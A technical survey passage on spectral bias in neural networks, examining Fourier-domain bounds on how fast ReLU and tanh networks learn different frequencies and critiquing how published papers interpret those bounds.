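Proposition 2 covers the case where each target has its own training run, which Equation 9 leaves out. The target is a function on $[0,1]$, sampled at $N$ evenly spaced points, whose only nonzero Fourier coefficient has size $A_0$ and is at frequency $k_0$. The network trains by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. The residual at $k_0$ then changes at a speed of $O(1/k_0)$.

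The proof again uses the product of response and velocity. The response at $k_0$ is $O(1/k_0)$ by Proposition 1. For the velocity, Parseval's theorem turns the loss into a sum over frequencies, and the triangle inequality splits its gradient into two parts. With $g_k$ for the response at frequency $k$, the result is

$$\|\nabla_\theta L\|\le 2A_0\,\|g_{k_0}\|+2\sum_k|\tilde f(k)|\,\|g_k\| .$$

The target enters only through the term with $A_0$, which is $O(1/k_0)$. Multiplied by the response, this term contributes $O(1/k_0^2)$ to the speed. The sum comes from the network's output at all frequencies and, for given weights, doesn't depend on $k_0$. Multiplied by the response, the sum contributes $O(1/k_0)$, which is larger and gives the stated bound.

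So the target's contribution to the update at its own frequency decays as $1/k_0^2$, faster than the proposition states. The weaker $1/k_0$ allows for updates in which the network corrects its output at other frequencies and changes the coefficient at $k_0$ as a side effect. If the output starts at zero, the sum is zero, and the initial speed is $O(1/k_0^2)$. The bound is very loose at the end of training. When the network fits the target exactly, its velocity is zero, but the right-hand side stays positive because the triangle inequality bounds the output and target terms separately, so they cannot cancel.

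The $O$ notation describes what happens as $k_0$ grows without limit, but $N$ samples can't distinguish frequencies above $N/2$ from lower ones. The bound still keeps roughly the same shape, because a jump sampled at $N$ points has a coefficient with magnitude proportional to $1/\sin(\pi k/N)$, which stays within a factor of $\pi/2$ of the $1/k$ law up to the highest frequency.

### What follows about time

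Suppose that throughout a run the response at frequency $k$ is at most $G/k$ and the parameter velocity is at most $V$. Then removing an error of size $A$ takes at least the time $Ak/C$ derived earlier, with $C=GV$. This minimum time grows in proportion to $k$ only if $G$ and $V$ are constants, but $G$ usually increases as the weights grow.

The kink formula shows how much the limit grows during training. If no kink moves faster than $v$, the motion of the kinks can change the coefficient at $k$ at a rate of at most $vS/k$, where $S$ is the total slope change $\sum_j|c_j|$. A fine piecewise-linear copy of $\sin mx$ on an interval of length $2\pi$ has $S\approx4m^2$. A network that has fitted $m=5$ therefore has $S\approx100$, and its limit at $k=5$ is $20v$. Once it has fitted $m=50$, $S$ is about 10,000 and the limit at $k=50$ is $200v$, ten times higher. A single $C$ for the whole run must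 be large enough for the end of training, which shortens the minimum time given by the bound.

With a fixed $C$, the bound partly determines the order in which the network removes errors at different frequencies. Suppose $C=1$, each error has size 1/2, and the network removes the error at $k=1$ by time 100. Removing the error at frequency $k$ takes at least time $k/2$, so the network must remove the errors at all frequencies above 200 later. The bound does not determine whether the network removes the errors at frequencies 2 to 200 before or after the one at $k=1$.

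The bound gives no maximum learning time, because learning can stop entirely. If every ReLU in a hidden layer is off on all the training data, the gradients of all the weights and biases up to that layer are zero and the network's waves never change, which satisfies any upper limit on speed. The bound gives no expected time either, because the argument doesn't show how close the actual speed comes to the limit. Proving which wave is learned first takes both upper and lower bounds on learning time, and Rahaman and colleagues supply only lower bounds. For models that add up fixed functions with trainable weights, Wang and Gu compare an upper bound on one wave's learning time with a lower bound on another's. If the upper bound is smaller, the first wave is learned first. Wang and Gu caution that lower frequencies don't always converge faster, even when both kinds of bound are available.

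For gradient flow, the same ingredients give a stronger minimum. Every movement of the parameters uses up loss, because $dL/dt=-\|d\theta/dt\|^2$. Over a run of length $T$ that starts from loss $L_0$, the parameters can therefore travel a distance of at most $\sqrt{L_0T}$. If the response never exceeds $G/k$, the coefficient at $k$ moves by at most $(G/k)\sqrt{L_0T}$, so

$$T\ge\frac{A^2k^2}{G^2L_0}.$$

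For a single wave and a network that starts at zero, the loss is $L_0=2A^2$, with $A^2$ each from $k$ and $-k$. The minimum time is $k^2/(2G^2)$, whatever the amplitude. It grows as $k^2$ instead of $k$ because the velocity can't stay at its maximum as the loss decreases. This is the time counterpart of the $1/k_0^2$ term in Proposition 2. The damping coefficient $K_{kk}$ from the chain rule is the square of the response, so it is at most $G^2/k^2$. According to Wang and Gu, Rahaman and colleagues' explanation is based on the decay of this coefficient.

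If the kinks can't move, the response falls as $1/k^2$ and the same argument gives a minimum time that grows as $k^4$. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) works out an actual time for a model of this kind, with an activation function called FReX. Each training step multiplies the error at frequency $\xi$, counted in cycles per unit length, by

$$1-\frac{8\varepsilon}{\left(1+(2\pi\xi)^2\right)^2},$$

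where the step size $\varepsilon$ is below 1/8. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error at $\xi=1$ shrinks to about 37% of its starting value in roughly 2,050 steps. At $\xi=2$ this takes about 31,600 steps, or 15 times as many. After $n$ steps the model has learned frequencies up to the order of $n^{1/4}$. This is a prediction, because the formula gives the speed itself at every frequency. The growth as $k^4$ matches the minimum, but the minimum alone could not have shown that the model learns that fast.

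### The sine-wave experiment

Rahaman and colleagues tested the order of learning on sums of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles on $[0,1]$ in steps of 5. They trained a network with six hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps. They recorded the size of each Fourier coefficient every 100 steps and averaged over ten runs with random phases. All ten waves had amplitude 1 in one setting, while in the other the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50.

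The network learned the lower frequencies first in both settings. The result is strong because it held even when amplitude rose with frequency. In that setting, the wave at frequency 50 accounts for 26% of the target's mean square and the wave at frequency 5 for only 0.26%, so a network that removed the largest errors first would have learned the highest frequencies first. Averaging over phases also makes it unlikely that one chance alignment produced the order.

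The paper presents its results as colour maps of each coefficient's size divided by the target amplitude. It reports no learning times for individual frequencies, so the results don't show whether learning time grew as $k$, $k^2$ or some other power. The maps also leave out phase, so a wave with the right amplitude in the wrong position would look fully learned.

The main text describes the training as full-batch gradient descent, but the appendix specifies Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Equation 9 still holds, because the chain rule applies to any parameter velocity. Proposition 2 and the $k^2$ minimum don't apply, since both assume the velocity is the negative loss gradient. Adam can keep taking sizeable steps when gradients are small, so it could learn a weakly responding frequency sooner than plain gradient descent would. The experiment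 is good evidence that a common optimiser produces spectral bias, but it doesn't test the theory's limits on learning speed.

A later variant suggests that those limits weren't what stopped the network from learning more of the target. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, trained the same architecture on 200 points and the same ten frequencies for 60,000 iterations, with amplitudes that rose to a peak and fell again. With the ordinary squared loss, the final mean squared error was 0.202. With an added term that penalises differences in size between the network's Fourier coefficients and the target's, it was 0.018 at the best weighting. Proposition 1 applies equally to both networks, so the decay of the response doesn't by itself explain why the first network had learned so little of the target by the end of training.

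### Why fitted high frequencies are fragile

In the earlier perturbation experiment, small random changes to a trained network's weights erased its high frequencies before its low ones, which fits the kink formula well. Sliding the output sideways by a distance $s$ multiplies each coefficient by $e^{-iks}$, so the response to the shift has size $k|\tilde f(k)|$. All the waves in that experiment had the same amplitude, so the response at 50 cycles was five times the response at 10.

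Random changes to the weights move the kinks by different amounts, so their contributions drift out of phase. If each kink shifts independently by a normally distributed distance with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average coefficient is multiplied by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.005$, the spacing of 200 samples on $[0,1]$, the average coefficient keeps 95% of its size for a wave of 10 cycles and 29% for a wave of 50 cycles.

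High frequencies respond weakly to the parameters while the slopes are small, but they can respond more strongly than low frequencies once the network has fitted them. A weak response therefore doesn't fully explain why the network learns high frequencies slowly, and the response measured in a trained network is a poor guide to how quickly it learned.

As shown earlier, the attempted proof that settings with strong high frequencies fill little of the parameter space gives no bound below a cutoff frequency. Even a better bound on their volume wouldn't give a learning time. The volume determines how often randomly drawn weights land on one of these settings, but gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it may reach a tiny region quickly or miss a large one.

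### When the limit becomes a rate

A year after the first version of the paper by Rahaman and colleagues appeared, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) wrote in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* that neither it nor Xu's work "makes an explicit prediction of the speed of convergence". They also objected to the assumption that the output vanishes outside a bounded region, and predicted learning times that grow as $k^2$ for waves on a circle. Their judgement on speed is fair, since Equation 9 has an unspecified constant and no lower limit. The equation shows only that the upper limit on the residual's rate of change decays with frequency, although Rahaman and colleagues write that it shows the rate itself decaying, as in their sine-wave experiment.

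*Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, the 2026 paper that puts a proportionality sign in front of the $O$, applies this reading to diffusion inversion, which runs an image generator backwards to find the noise that would produce a given picture. For inputs with little fine detail, the recovered noise lacks high frequencies, and new images made from it are blurred. The paper's explanation is that, because the update bound is small at high frequencies, the learning updates there are negligible and the network's prediction of the noise is roughly zero. For a network trained to predict the clean image instead, it describes the convergence rate as "fast" at low frequencies.

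Neither step follows from the bound. An update below $C/k$ is negligible only if $C$ is small compared with $k$, and the paper doesn't estimate $C$. An upper limit also can't show that learning is fast at any frequency. The argument then switches between two kinds of frequency. The bound concerns response frequency, but the flat spectrum that the network supposedly can't fit is the noise's spectrum over image frequencies. A network that copied its input would reproduce noise with a flat image spectrum, although its response would be linear and contain no fast oscillation.

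The paper's measurements don't depend on this argument. The blurring appears with two different architectures, and switching the prediction target to the clean image improved the high-frequency score in 96.6% of comparisons. These results support the claim that the prediction target matters, but don't show whether slow learning at high frequencies is the cause.

Chakraborty and colleagues go further and give an equation for the speed of learning. In their appendix, the coefficient at each frequency approaches its target at its own rate $\Theta(k)$, and they cite Rahaman and colleagues for the statement that $\Theta(k)$ is larger at low frequencies and causes the spectral bias. The equation assumes that the tangent kernel stays constant during training and doesn't mix frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues make neither assumption and derive no such rate. Chakraborty and colleagues also suggest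 that low frequencies come first because they dominate the error early in training. That may well hold for turbulent flows, where most of the energy is at low frequencies, but the sine-wave experiment with rising amplitudes shows that the bias also occurs when low frequencies don't dominate the error.

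## Bounds for smooth activations and for deep networks in general

The bounds for ReLU networks come from kinks, but many networks have none. Tanh networks, for example, are smooth everywhere. Their Fourier coefficients decay because of this smoothness, and the more derivatives a function has, the faster its coefficients shrink. This link between smoothness and decay led to the first theorems on the frequency principle, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, and then to bounds for deep networks with almost any activation.

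### From smoothness to decay

In the ReLU calculation, integrating by parts once gave a factor of $1/k$. A smoother function allows more rounds. If $f$ and its first $p-1$ derivatives vanish at both ends of an interval, then

$$\tilde f(k)=\frac{1}{(ik)^p}\int f^{(p)}(x)\,e^{-ikx}\,dx,\qquad |\tilde f(k)|\le\frac{1}{|k|^p}\int|f^{(p)}(x)|\,dx .$$

Wang and Gu prove a version of this for boxes in any number of dimensions. If the function has $\nu+1$ integrable derivatives, and those of order below $\nu$ vanish on the boundary, its transform falls at least as fast as $k^{-(\nu+1)}$. A function that isn't zero on the boundary has $\nu=0$, however smooth it is inside. For example, polynomials on $[-1,1]$ have infinitely many derivatives, but their transforms generally fall only as $1/k$.

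Counting whole derivatives can underestimate how fast a function's Fourier transform decays. The hat function has one integrable derivative, and its second derivative consists of three delta functions, so the rule gives $1/k$ when the true decay is $1/k^2$. The same underestimate weakens the results for deep ReLU networks below.

### One hidden layer of tanh units

Take a network with one input and $m$ hidden units, $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\tanh(w_jx+b_j)$. The tanh function doesn't die away at infinity, but its derivative does, and the derivative has the transform $\pi k/\sinh(\pi k/2)$. Dividing by $ik$ gives the transform of tanh for $k\ne0$, and stretching and shifting the input then gives the transform of one unit:

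$$\widetilde{\tanh(wx+b)}(k)=-\frac{i\pi}{|w|}\,\frac{e^{ibk/w}}{\sinh(\pi k/2w)} .$$

For large arguments $\sinh u$ is close to $e^u/2$, so the size of this transform is about $(2\pi/|w|)\,e^{-\pi|k|/2|w|}$. The exponent depends on the ratio of two lengths, the distance of about $1/|w|$ over which the unit switches from −1 to 1 and the wavelength $2\pi/|k|$. When the two are equal, the exponential factor is $e^{-\pi^2}$, or about 0.00005. Whether a weight is "small" therefore depends on the scale of the inputs. If the inputs are rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of −10 to 10, the same unit needs a weight ten times as large.

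Xu and later Xu and colleagues carried this factor into the gradient. Write the residual at frequency $k$ as $\tilde r(k)=A(k)e^{i\varphi(k)}$, with size $A$ and phase $\varphi$, and let $L(k)=\tfrac12A(k)^2$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial a_j}=A(k)\,\frac{\pi}{|w_j|\sinh(\pi k/2w_j)}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{b_jk}{w_j}-\varphi(k)\right).$$

The derivatives with respect to $b_j$ and $w_j$ have the same form, with extra powers of $k$ and $1/w_j$. Each is the product of the remaining error, $e^{-\pi|k|/2|w_j|}$, and a function $F$ that varies much more slowly with $k$. $F$ can grow like $1/|w_j|^3$ as the weight shrinks, although the review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) describes it as $O(1)$. This growth hardly affects a comparison between two frequencies at the same unit, because the powers of $w_j$ largely cancel.

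The formula shows how strongly the preference for low frequencies depends on the weight. The table gives the ratio of the output's response at $k=5$ to its response at $k=1$ when one parameter changes slightly.

| Unit | Change in output weight $a$ | Change in bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, $w=0.5$ | 0.0000035 | 0.000017 |
| tanh, $w=1$ | 0.0018 | 0.0089 |
| tanh, $w=5$ | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| tanh, $w=20$ | 0.20 | 0.98 |
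| ReLU, any $w$ | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A tanh unit with a small weight responds almost only to the low frequency. With a large weight it is nearly a step, and moving a step changes the output by a narrow spike, which contains all frequencies about equally. The ratios for a ReLU unit don't depend on its weight. A ReLU unit has a weaker bias toward low frequencies than a tanh unit with a small weight, but a stronger one than a steep tanh unit. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* says that piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU weaken the spectral bias, which is true only in the first comparison.

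### Two theorems for small weights

The theorems of Xu and colleagues turn the exponential factor into a statement about almost all small weights. Fix two frequencies $0<k_1<k_2$ at which the target has nonzero coefficients, and let $B_\delta$ be the ball of radius $\delta$ around zero in the space of input weights $(w_1,\dots,w_m)$. There are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that, for small enough $\delta$, the inequality

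$$\left|\frac{\partial L(k_1)}{\partial\theta}\right|>\left|\frac{\partial L(k_2)}{\partial\theta}\right|\quad\text{for every parameter }\theta$$

holds on all of $B_\delta$ except a fraction of at most $Ce^{-c/\delta}$. The constants depend on the two frequencies, the target's coefficients there, the number of units, and the largest output weight and bias.

The proof starts from the fact that a network with tiny input weights has almost no output at $k_1$ or $k_2$. The residual at both frequencies is therefore nearly the negative of the target, so the errors $A(k_1)$ and $A(k_2)$ are essentially fixed. The exponential factor is larger at $k_1$ than at $k_2$ by a factor of about $e^{\pi(k_2-k_1)/2|w_j|}$. In the derivative with respect to $a_j$, this difference can be offset only if the sine is almost zero at $k_1$. That happens when $w_j$ lies in one of many very narrow intervals, whose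 total length is exponentially small in $1/\delta$. For frequencies one unit apart, the factor $e^{-\pi(k_2-k_1)/2\delta}$ is about $1.5\times10^{-7}$ at $\delta=0.1$ and 0.21 at $\delta=1$.

The inequality covers every parameter because the proof assumes that all biases are nonzero. Many networks start with zero biases, which makes every unit an odd function of $x$. If the target's part at $k_1$ is even and its part at $k_2$ is odd, the output weights get almost no gradient from $k_1$, and the inequality can fail for them. The biases do get a gradient from $k_1$, so the network may still learn it first.

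Xu had proved a weaker version in 2018, in which the fraction of good weights tends to 1 as $\delta\to0$, without a rate. He also showed that when a low and a high frequency make gradient contributions of equal size for some parameter, the network must already have nearly learned the low frequency, provided the high-frequency error is bounded and the weights are small enough. If the high-frequency error is large enough, the contributions can be equal while the low frequency is still far from learned. Because of the exponential factor, the higher of two frequencies one unit apart needs an error about 6.6 million times as large to match the lower one's contribution for a unit with $w=0.1$, but only 1.4 times as large when $w=5$.

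The second theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns speed. They assume a target with only two frequencies, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and train on the loss $L=L(k_1)+L(k_2)$. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the two parts, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dL(k_1)}{dt}=-\|g_1\|^2-g_1\cdot g_2,\qquad\frac{dL(k_2)}{dt}=-\|g_2\|^2-g_1\cdot g_2 .$$

The interaction term is the same in both equations, so where the first theorem makes $g_1$ larger in every component, $L(k_1)$ falls, and falls faster than $L(k_2)$. The high-frequency loss $L(k_2)$ may even rise for a while if the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions.

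Restricting the loss to two frequencies makes the cancellation possible, but it also changes the training problem. A tanh network's output contains every frequency, and the ordinary squared error penalises all of them, including those absent from the target, whereas the theorem keeps only two. The theorem also compares absolute speeds at a single moment, so it doesn't show which of two errors of different sizes falls to 1% of its starting value first.

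### Why the weights have to be small

The radius $\delta$ limits the length of the whole weight vector, which is a strict condition for a wide network. In the three-sine experiment, Xu and colleagues used 8,000 tanh units with initial weights of standard deviation 0.1, so the initial weight vector had a length of about 9.

A network also can't learn high frequencies while its weights stay in the ball. If all input weights are at most 0.1, a Fourier coefficient of size 1 at $k=5$ would require output weights adding up to about $2\times10^{32}$. Either the weights grow and the theorems stop applying, or the exponential formula doesn't describe the training data.

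The three-sine network did learn $\sin5x$, and part of the reason is that the formula integrates over the whole line while the data cover one period. On that interval $\tanh(0.1x)$ is almost a straight line. Its values at the two ends differ, so its Fourier coefficients fall roughly as $1/k$, as in the rule for polynomials. Xu noted in 2018 that he had ignored the effect of a finite window and argued that the power would still fall with frequency. The power does fall, but with $1/k$ decay the response at $k=5$ is one fifth of the response at $k=1$, whereas the exponential formula at $w=0.1$ gives a ratio of about $5\times10^{-28}$.

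Experiments with different initial weights agree qualitatively with the theorems. Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network to map the coordinates of a pixel in a photograph to its brightness, using every other column of pixels. When the initial weights had standard deviation 0.08, the five main frequencies along one row of the picture converged from low to high. With standard deviation 1, they converged in no clear order, and the network fitted the training pixels but gave very noisy output at the pixels in between. The steep units in the table would produce both the lack of order and the noise, because they respond to high frequencies about as readily as to low ones and the training data don't remove the fast oscillations between samples.

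The starting scale of the parameters matters throughout training in large networks. Xu trained large tanh networks to classify handwritten digits from three starting scales between 0.06 and 0.6, and the average size of the parameters hardly changed. In small networks the weights often grew as the network fitted higher frequencies, which is consistent with the argument that small weights can't represent those frequencies.

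Xu also argued that the analysis carries over to other networks, because most activations have decaying spectra and composing continuous functions gives a continuous function. The argument is only qualitative, and Xu noted that it can't separate the effect of depth from that of width and doesn't cover training near local minima.

### Deep networks in three stages

*Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds for networks of any depth and width by using a count of derivatives instead of the exact transform. The bounds compare the loss change above a cutoff frequency $R$ with the total loss change.

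Their central assumption is that the target and all activations have $s$ derivatives that stay bounded on bounded regions (their paper writes $k$ for $s$). ReLU has $s=1$, while tanh and sigmoid allow any $s$. A smooth cutoff function makes the network and the target zero far from the data. Training is gradient flow on the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, and the parameters must stay within a fixed distance of zero for all time.

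For the squared loss, the square root of the data density must also have $s$ bounded derivatives, because the frequencies in the theorem are those of the residual multiplied by that square root. A uniform density on an interval, the usual choice in experiments, jumps to zero at the ends, so it fails this condition. A second set of results requires only a bounded density and covers other losses, including the average of $|r|^p$ for any $p\ge2$.

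The proofs rest on how many derivatives the network's output and its gradient have. The output has $s$ derivatives, but its gradient with respect to the parameters has only $s-1$, because changing a weight or bias inside the network brings in the derivative of the activation. Moving a kink in a ReLU network loses one power of $k$ for the same reason. Frequency $\mathbf k$ contributes $q(\mathbf k)=|\tilde r(\mathbf k)|^2$ to the loss, and the gradient of $q$ contains the product of the residual's Fourier transform and that of the output's gradient. The derivative counts of these two factors add, so the gradient of $q$ has a finite integral even after multiplication by $(1+k^2)^{m/2}$, for any $m$ up to $s+(s-1)=2s-1$.

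For the initial stage, let $L^+$ be the part of the loss above the cutoff. For the squared loss and $1\le m\le2s-1$, Luo and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{|dL^+/dt|}{|dL/dt|}\le\frac{C}{R^m}\qquad\text{for }0<t\le T .$$

The proof needs only a few steps. Under gradient flow the total loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2$, and the chain rule gives the rate for the high-frequency part, so

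$$\frac{|dL^+/dt|}{|dL/dt|}\le\frac{1}{\|\nabla_\theta L\|}\int_{|\mathbf k|>R}\|\nabla_\theta q(\mathbf k)\|\,d\mathbf k\le\frac{1}{R^m}\,\frac{\int(1+k^2)^{m/2}\,\|\nabla_\theta q(\mathbf k)\|\,d\mathbf k}{\|\nabla_\theta L\|} .$$

The second inequality holds because $(1+k^2)^{m/2}$ is larger than $R^m$ everywhere above the cutoff. The remaining integral is finite and stays bounded during training because the parameters do. The gradient in the denominator can't reach zero by time $T$, since gradient flow with $s\ge2$ never reaches a stationary point in finite time. For $s=1$, Luo and colleagues have to assume that the gradient stays nonzero up to time $T$. $C$ is the largest value of the last fraction up to time $T$, so it can grow without limit as $T$ increases and the gradient shrinks.

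For other losses the squared error may rise and fall during training, and its rate of change can be zero. The initial-stage result for these losses therefore bounds how much of the output's movement lies above $R$, with $m$ between 1 and $s-1$. The intermediate-stage theorem uses whole periods. Over any period from $T_1$ to $T_2$ in which the squared error falls by at least half,

$$\frac{\int_{T_1}^{T_2}|dL^+/dt|\,dt}{\int_{T_1}^{T_2}|dL/dt|\,dt}\le C\,\sqrt{T_2-T_1}\;R^{-m},\qquad 1\le m\le s-1 .$$

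The square root comes from the earlier limit on how far gradient flow can move the parameters in a given time. If the error takes 100 times as long to halve, the bound is ten times weaker. Some weakening is unavoidable because late in training most of the remaining error is at high frequencies, and so most of the change in loss is too.

The final-stage theorem applies when the parameters converge to a point with zero loss where the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is positive definite. The loss then rises in every direction away from that point, and a single constant $C$ works for all time, again with $m$ up to $s-1$. The proof requires $\sqrt L/\|\nabla_\theta L\|$ to stay finite as its numerator and denominator go to zero. Near such a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, and this ratio is at most about $1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue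 of the Hessian. A nearly flat direction has a small $\lambda$ and therefore makes $C$ very large.

Luo and colleagues illustrated the theorems by training a tanh network with hidden layers of 200 and 50 units on 300 samples of a sum of 500 sine waves, with amplitudes falling as $1/j$. Early in training, the high-frequency share of the loss change fell steadily as the cutoff rose, and the network had learned only the lowest of the main frequencies. Late in training, the share fell only once the cutoff passed a certain frequency, and only the high-frequency peaks still had large errors. At a fixed cutoff, the share grew with the length of the training period, which is consistent with the square root in the bound. The trends agree with the theorems, but Luo and colleagues used Adam instead of gradient flow and didn't estimate $m$ or $C$ from the curves.

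### Where the theorems apply

Luo and colleagues list ReLU among the activations that their results cover, but most of the results exclude it. The intermediate-stage and final-stage theorems, and the initial-stage theorem for losses other than the squared loss, require $m$ to be between 1 and $s-1$. ReLU has $s=1$, so no $m$ qualifies. The initial-stage theorem for the squared loss allows ReLU with $m=1$, but it needs the smooth-density condition, which uniformly spread data on an interval does not meet, so none of the theorems covers a ReLU network trained on such data.

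Part of this gap comes from counting only whole derivatives. With one input, the explicit kink formula shows that the residual falls as $1/k^2$ (if the target is no rougher than the network) and the response as $1/k$. Their product falls as $1/k^3$, so its sum above the cutoff falls as $1/R^2$, faster than the theorem's $1/R$. Counting fractional derivatives would probably give a weak result for ReLU in the intermediate stage too. The response has jumps, but its transform stays square-integrable after multiplication by $k^m$ for any $m$ below 1/2. The same proof should work with such an $m$, though Luo and colleagues state no such theorem.

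The final-stage theorem has a different problem, which also affects tanh networks. The network used to illustrate it has 10,501 parameters and 300 training points. At a point with zero training error, the Hessian of the squared loss is a sum of one rank-one matrix per training point, so at most 300 of its 10,501 eigenvalues are positive and the rest are zero. Any network with more parameters than data points has zero eigenvalues at such a point, so it never satisfies the theorem's condition.

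The flat directions remain even with infinite data. If a tanh network has one more hidden unit than the target needs, that unit's output weight can be zero, and its input weight and bias then have no effect on the loss. ReLU networks always have flat directions, because doubling a unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged.

The proof needs only a finite upper bound on $\sqrt L/\|\nabla_\theta L\|$, not a positive-definite Hessian. On a finite training set, such a bound exists whenever the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel on the training points stays above zero, even if the minimum is flat in thousands of directions. The constant then depends on that eigenvalue.

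Even when their assumptions hold, these theorems, like the update bound for ReLU networks, can't be used to rank two given frequencies. They limit only the combined contribution of all frequencies above a cutoff, and the constant depends on the training path, so nobody can compute it before training. With $C=20$ and $m=1$, at most half of the loss change comes from frequencies above 40, which doesn't determine the order of $k=3$ and $k=30$. The tanh theorems of Xu and colleagues compare two given frequencies, but only for one hidden layer and weights close to zero.

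The share of the loss change above a cutoff can also be small without spectral bias. Wang and Gu's Fourier-wave model, described earlier, learns every frequency at the same rate. They tested it with frequencies from −20 to 20 and a target whose coefficient at frequency $p$ is $(1+|p|)^{-2}$. Only about 0.03% of the loss change came from frequencies above 10, because the target's coefficients there are so small. A bound of the form $C/R^m$ therefore holds for this model too, and would hold for almost any model learning a smooth target for the same reason.

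Wang and Gu avoid this by dividing the change at each frequency by the target's coefficient there. For models whose initial output is zero, they prove that this relative change tends to zero as frequency increases if the fixed functions' coefficients fall faster than the target's. The bound holds throughout training, but its constant can be large when the fixed functions are nearly redundant, so it may not be informative at moderate frequencies.

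They checked this with 12 Legendre polynomials, a standard set of orthogonal polynomials, fitted to $|x|^{-0.3}$ on $[-1,1]$. After 2,000 steps, the average relative change was 4.14 times as large in the low-frequency band as in the high-frequency band. The factor of 4.14 comes entirely from what 12 smooth polynomials can represent, not from slower learning. Orthogonal functions of unit length are all learned at the same speed, and here each step removed 1% of the remaining error that the polynomials could remove, so training had effectively finished by step 2,000.

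## The assumption of a bounded domain

The bounds for ReLU networks assume that the output is zero far from the data, but the output of a trained ReLU network almost never is. Beyond its last kink, a network with one input continues as a straight line, so the integral $\int f(x)e^{-ikx}dx$ doesn't converge and the ordinary Fourier transform doesn't exist. The assumption of compact support is the "strong assumption" that Basri and colleagues objected to in the first bounds.

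To get around this problem, researchers keep the assumption of compact support, widen the definition of the Fourier transform, multiply the network by a smooth function that falls to zero, or cut the network off at the edge of some region. These four methods give very different spectra for the same network, even when it computes a straight line.

### One line, four spectra

Let the data lie in $[0,1]$ and let the network compute $f(x)=x$, for which two hidden units are enough. This function has no kinks and doesn't oscillate. Cutting it off at 0 and 1 gives

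$$\int_0^1 x\,e^{-ikx}\,dx=\frac{i}{k}\,e^{-ik}+\frac{e^{-ik}-1}{k^2}.$$

The $1/k$ term comes from the jump at $x=1$, where the function drops from 1 to 0. The $1/k^2$ term comes from the changes of slope at the two ends. When a wave completes $n$ whole cycles on the interval, $k=2\pi n$, the slope term is zero, and the coefficient has size $1/(2\pi n)$. At other frequencies the slope term is at most $2/k^2$, so near 50 cycles the jump term is over 150 times as large. A kink inside the interval with slope change $c$ would add $c/k^2$, which is smaller than the jump term once $k$ exceeds $c$.

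The table gives the size of the coefficient at 10 and 50 cycles for each treatment of the line. In the second row, the function returns to zero along a steep straight segment from $x=1$ to $x=1.01$. In the third, the line is multiplied by half a period of a cosine, which falls from 1 to 0 over a width of 0.01 on each side.

| Treatment of $f(x)=x$ | 10 cycles | 50 cycles | Decay at very high $k$ |
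|---|---|---|---|
| Zero outside $[0,1]$ | 0.0159 | 0.0032 | $1/k$ |
| Straight return to zero | 0.0157 | 0.0020 | $1/k^2$ |
| Smooth cutoff | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | $1/k^3$ |
| Tempered distribution | 0 | 0 | zero for all $k\neq0$ |

The decay rates in the last column have little bearing on the frequencies a network learns. At 10 cycles, the first three treatments agree to within 2%, because a drop over a width of 0.01 is nearly equivalent to a jump at wavelengths much longer than that.

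### What each treatment costs

Rahaman and colleagues defend compact support by pointing out that any ReLU network, restricted to a box, extends to a continuous piecewise-linear function that is zero far away, and that some other ReLU network computes this extension. This settles what networks can represent but not how they train, because gradient descent adjusts the original network, whose parameters don't directly control the added segment. The segment also adds kinks. In the table's second row the total slope change is 202, although the line itself has none, and the $1/k^2$ decay takes over only above $k\approx200$, or about 32 cycles. Returning to zero with smaller slopes would make the kinks smaller, but more of the function being analysed would then lie where there are no data.

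The published version of their paper also covers networks without compact support, by treating the output as a tempered distribution. This definition gives up on a value at each frequency and describes the transform by its effect on test functions $\varphi$, which are smooth and decay faster than any power:

$$\langle\tilde f,\varphi\rangle=\langle f,\tilde\varphi\rangle,\qquad \langle f,\varphi\rangle=\int f(\mathbf x)\,\varphi(\mathbf x)\,d\mathbf x .$$

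The right-hand side is finite because $f$ grows at most linearly while $\tilde\varphi$ decays quickly. With one input, this answers the objection well, because the sum over kinks, $-k^{-2}\sum_jc_je^{-ikx_j}$, holds unchanged at every $k\neq0$, and the straight lines at the two ends add only singular terms at $k=0$. The transform of $f(x)=x$ consists entirely of such singular terms.

With several inputs the price is much higher. Ramasinghe, MacDonald and Lucey (2022), in *On Regularizing Coordinate-MLPs*, work out the transform of a single hidden unit $\sigma(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x)$ in this sense. Up to a constant it is

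$$\frac{1}{|\mathbf w|}\,\tilde\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf k}{|\mathbf w|^2}\right)\delta_{\mathbf w}(\mathbf k),$$

where $\delta_{\mathbf w}$ is a delta distribution concentrated on the single line that, as noted earlier, carries the unit's whole spectrum. The transform has no finite size on that line, so a statement such as "the coefficient at $\mathbf k$ is at most $C/k^2$" no longer has a clear meaning. The same difficulty affects the extended proof by Rahaman and colleagues. Their formula for the transform survives, but some linear regions are now unbounded, and the decay rates they use hold for bounded polytopes. The indicator of a half-plane, for example, also has a transform concentrated on a line. Parseval's theorem is lost as well, since a function that grows without limit has no finite mean square over all space.

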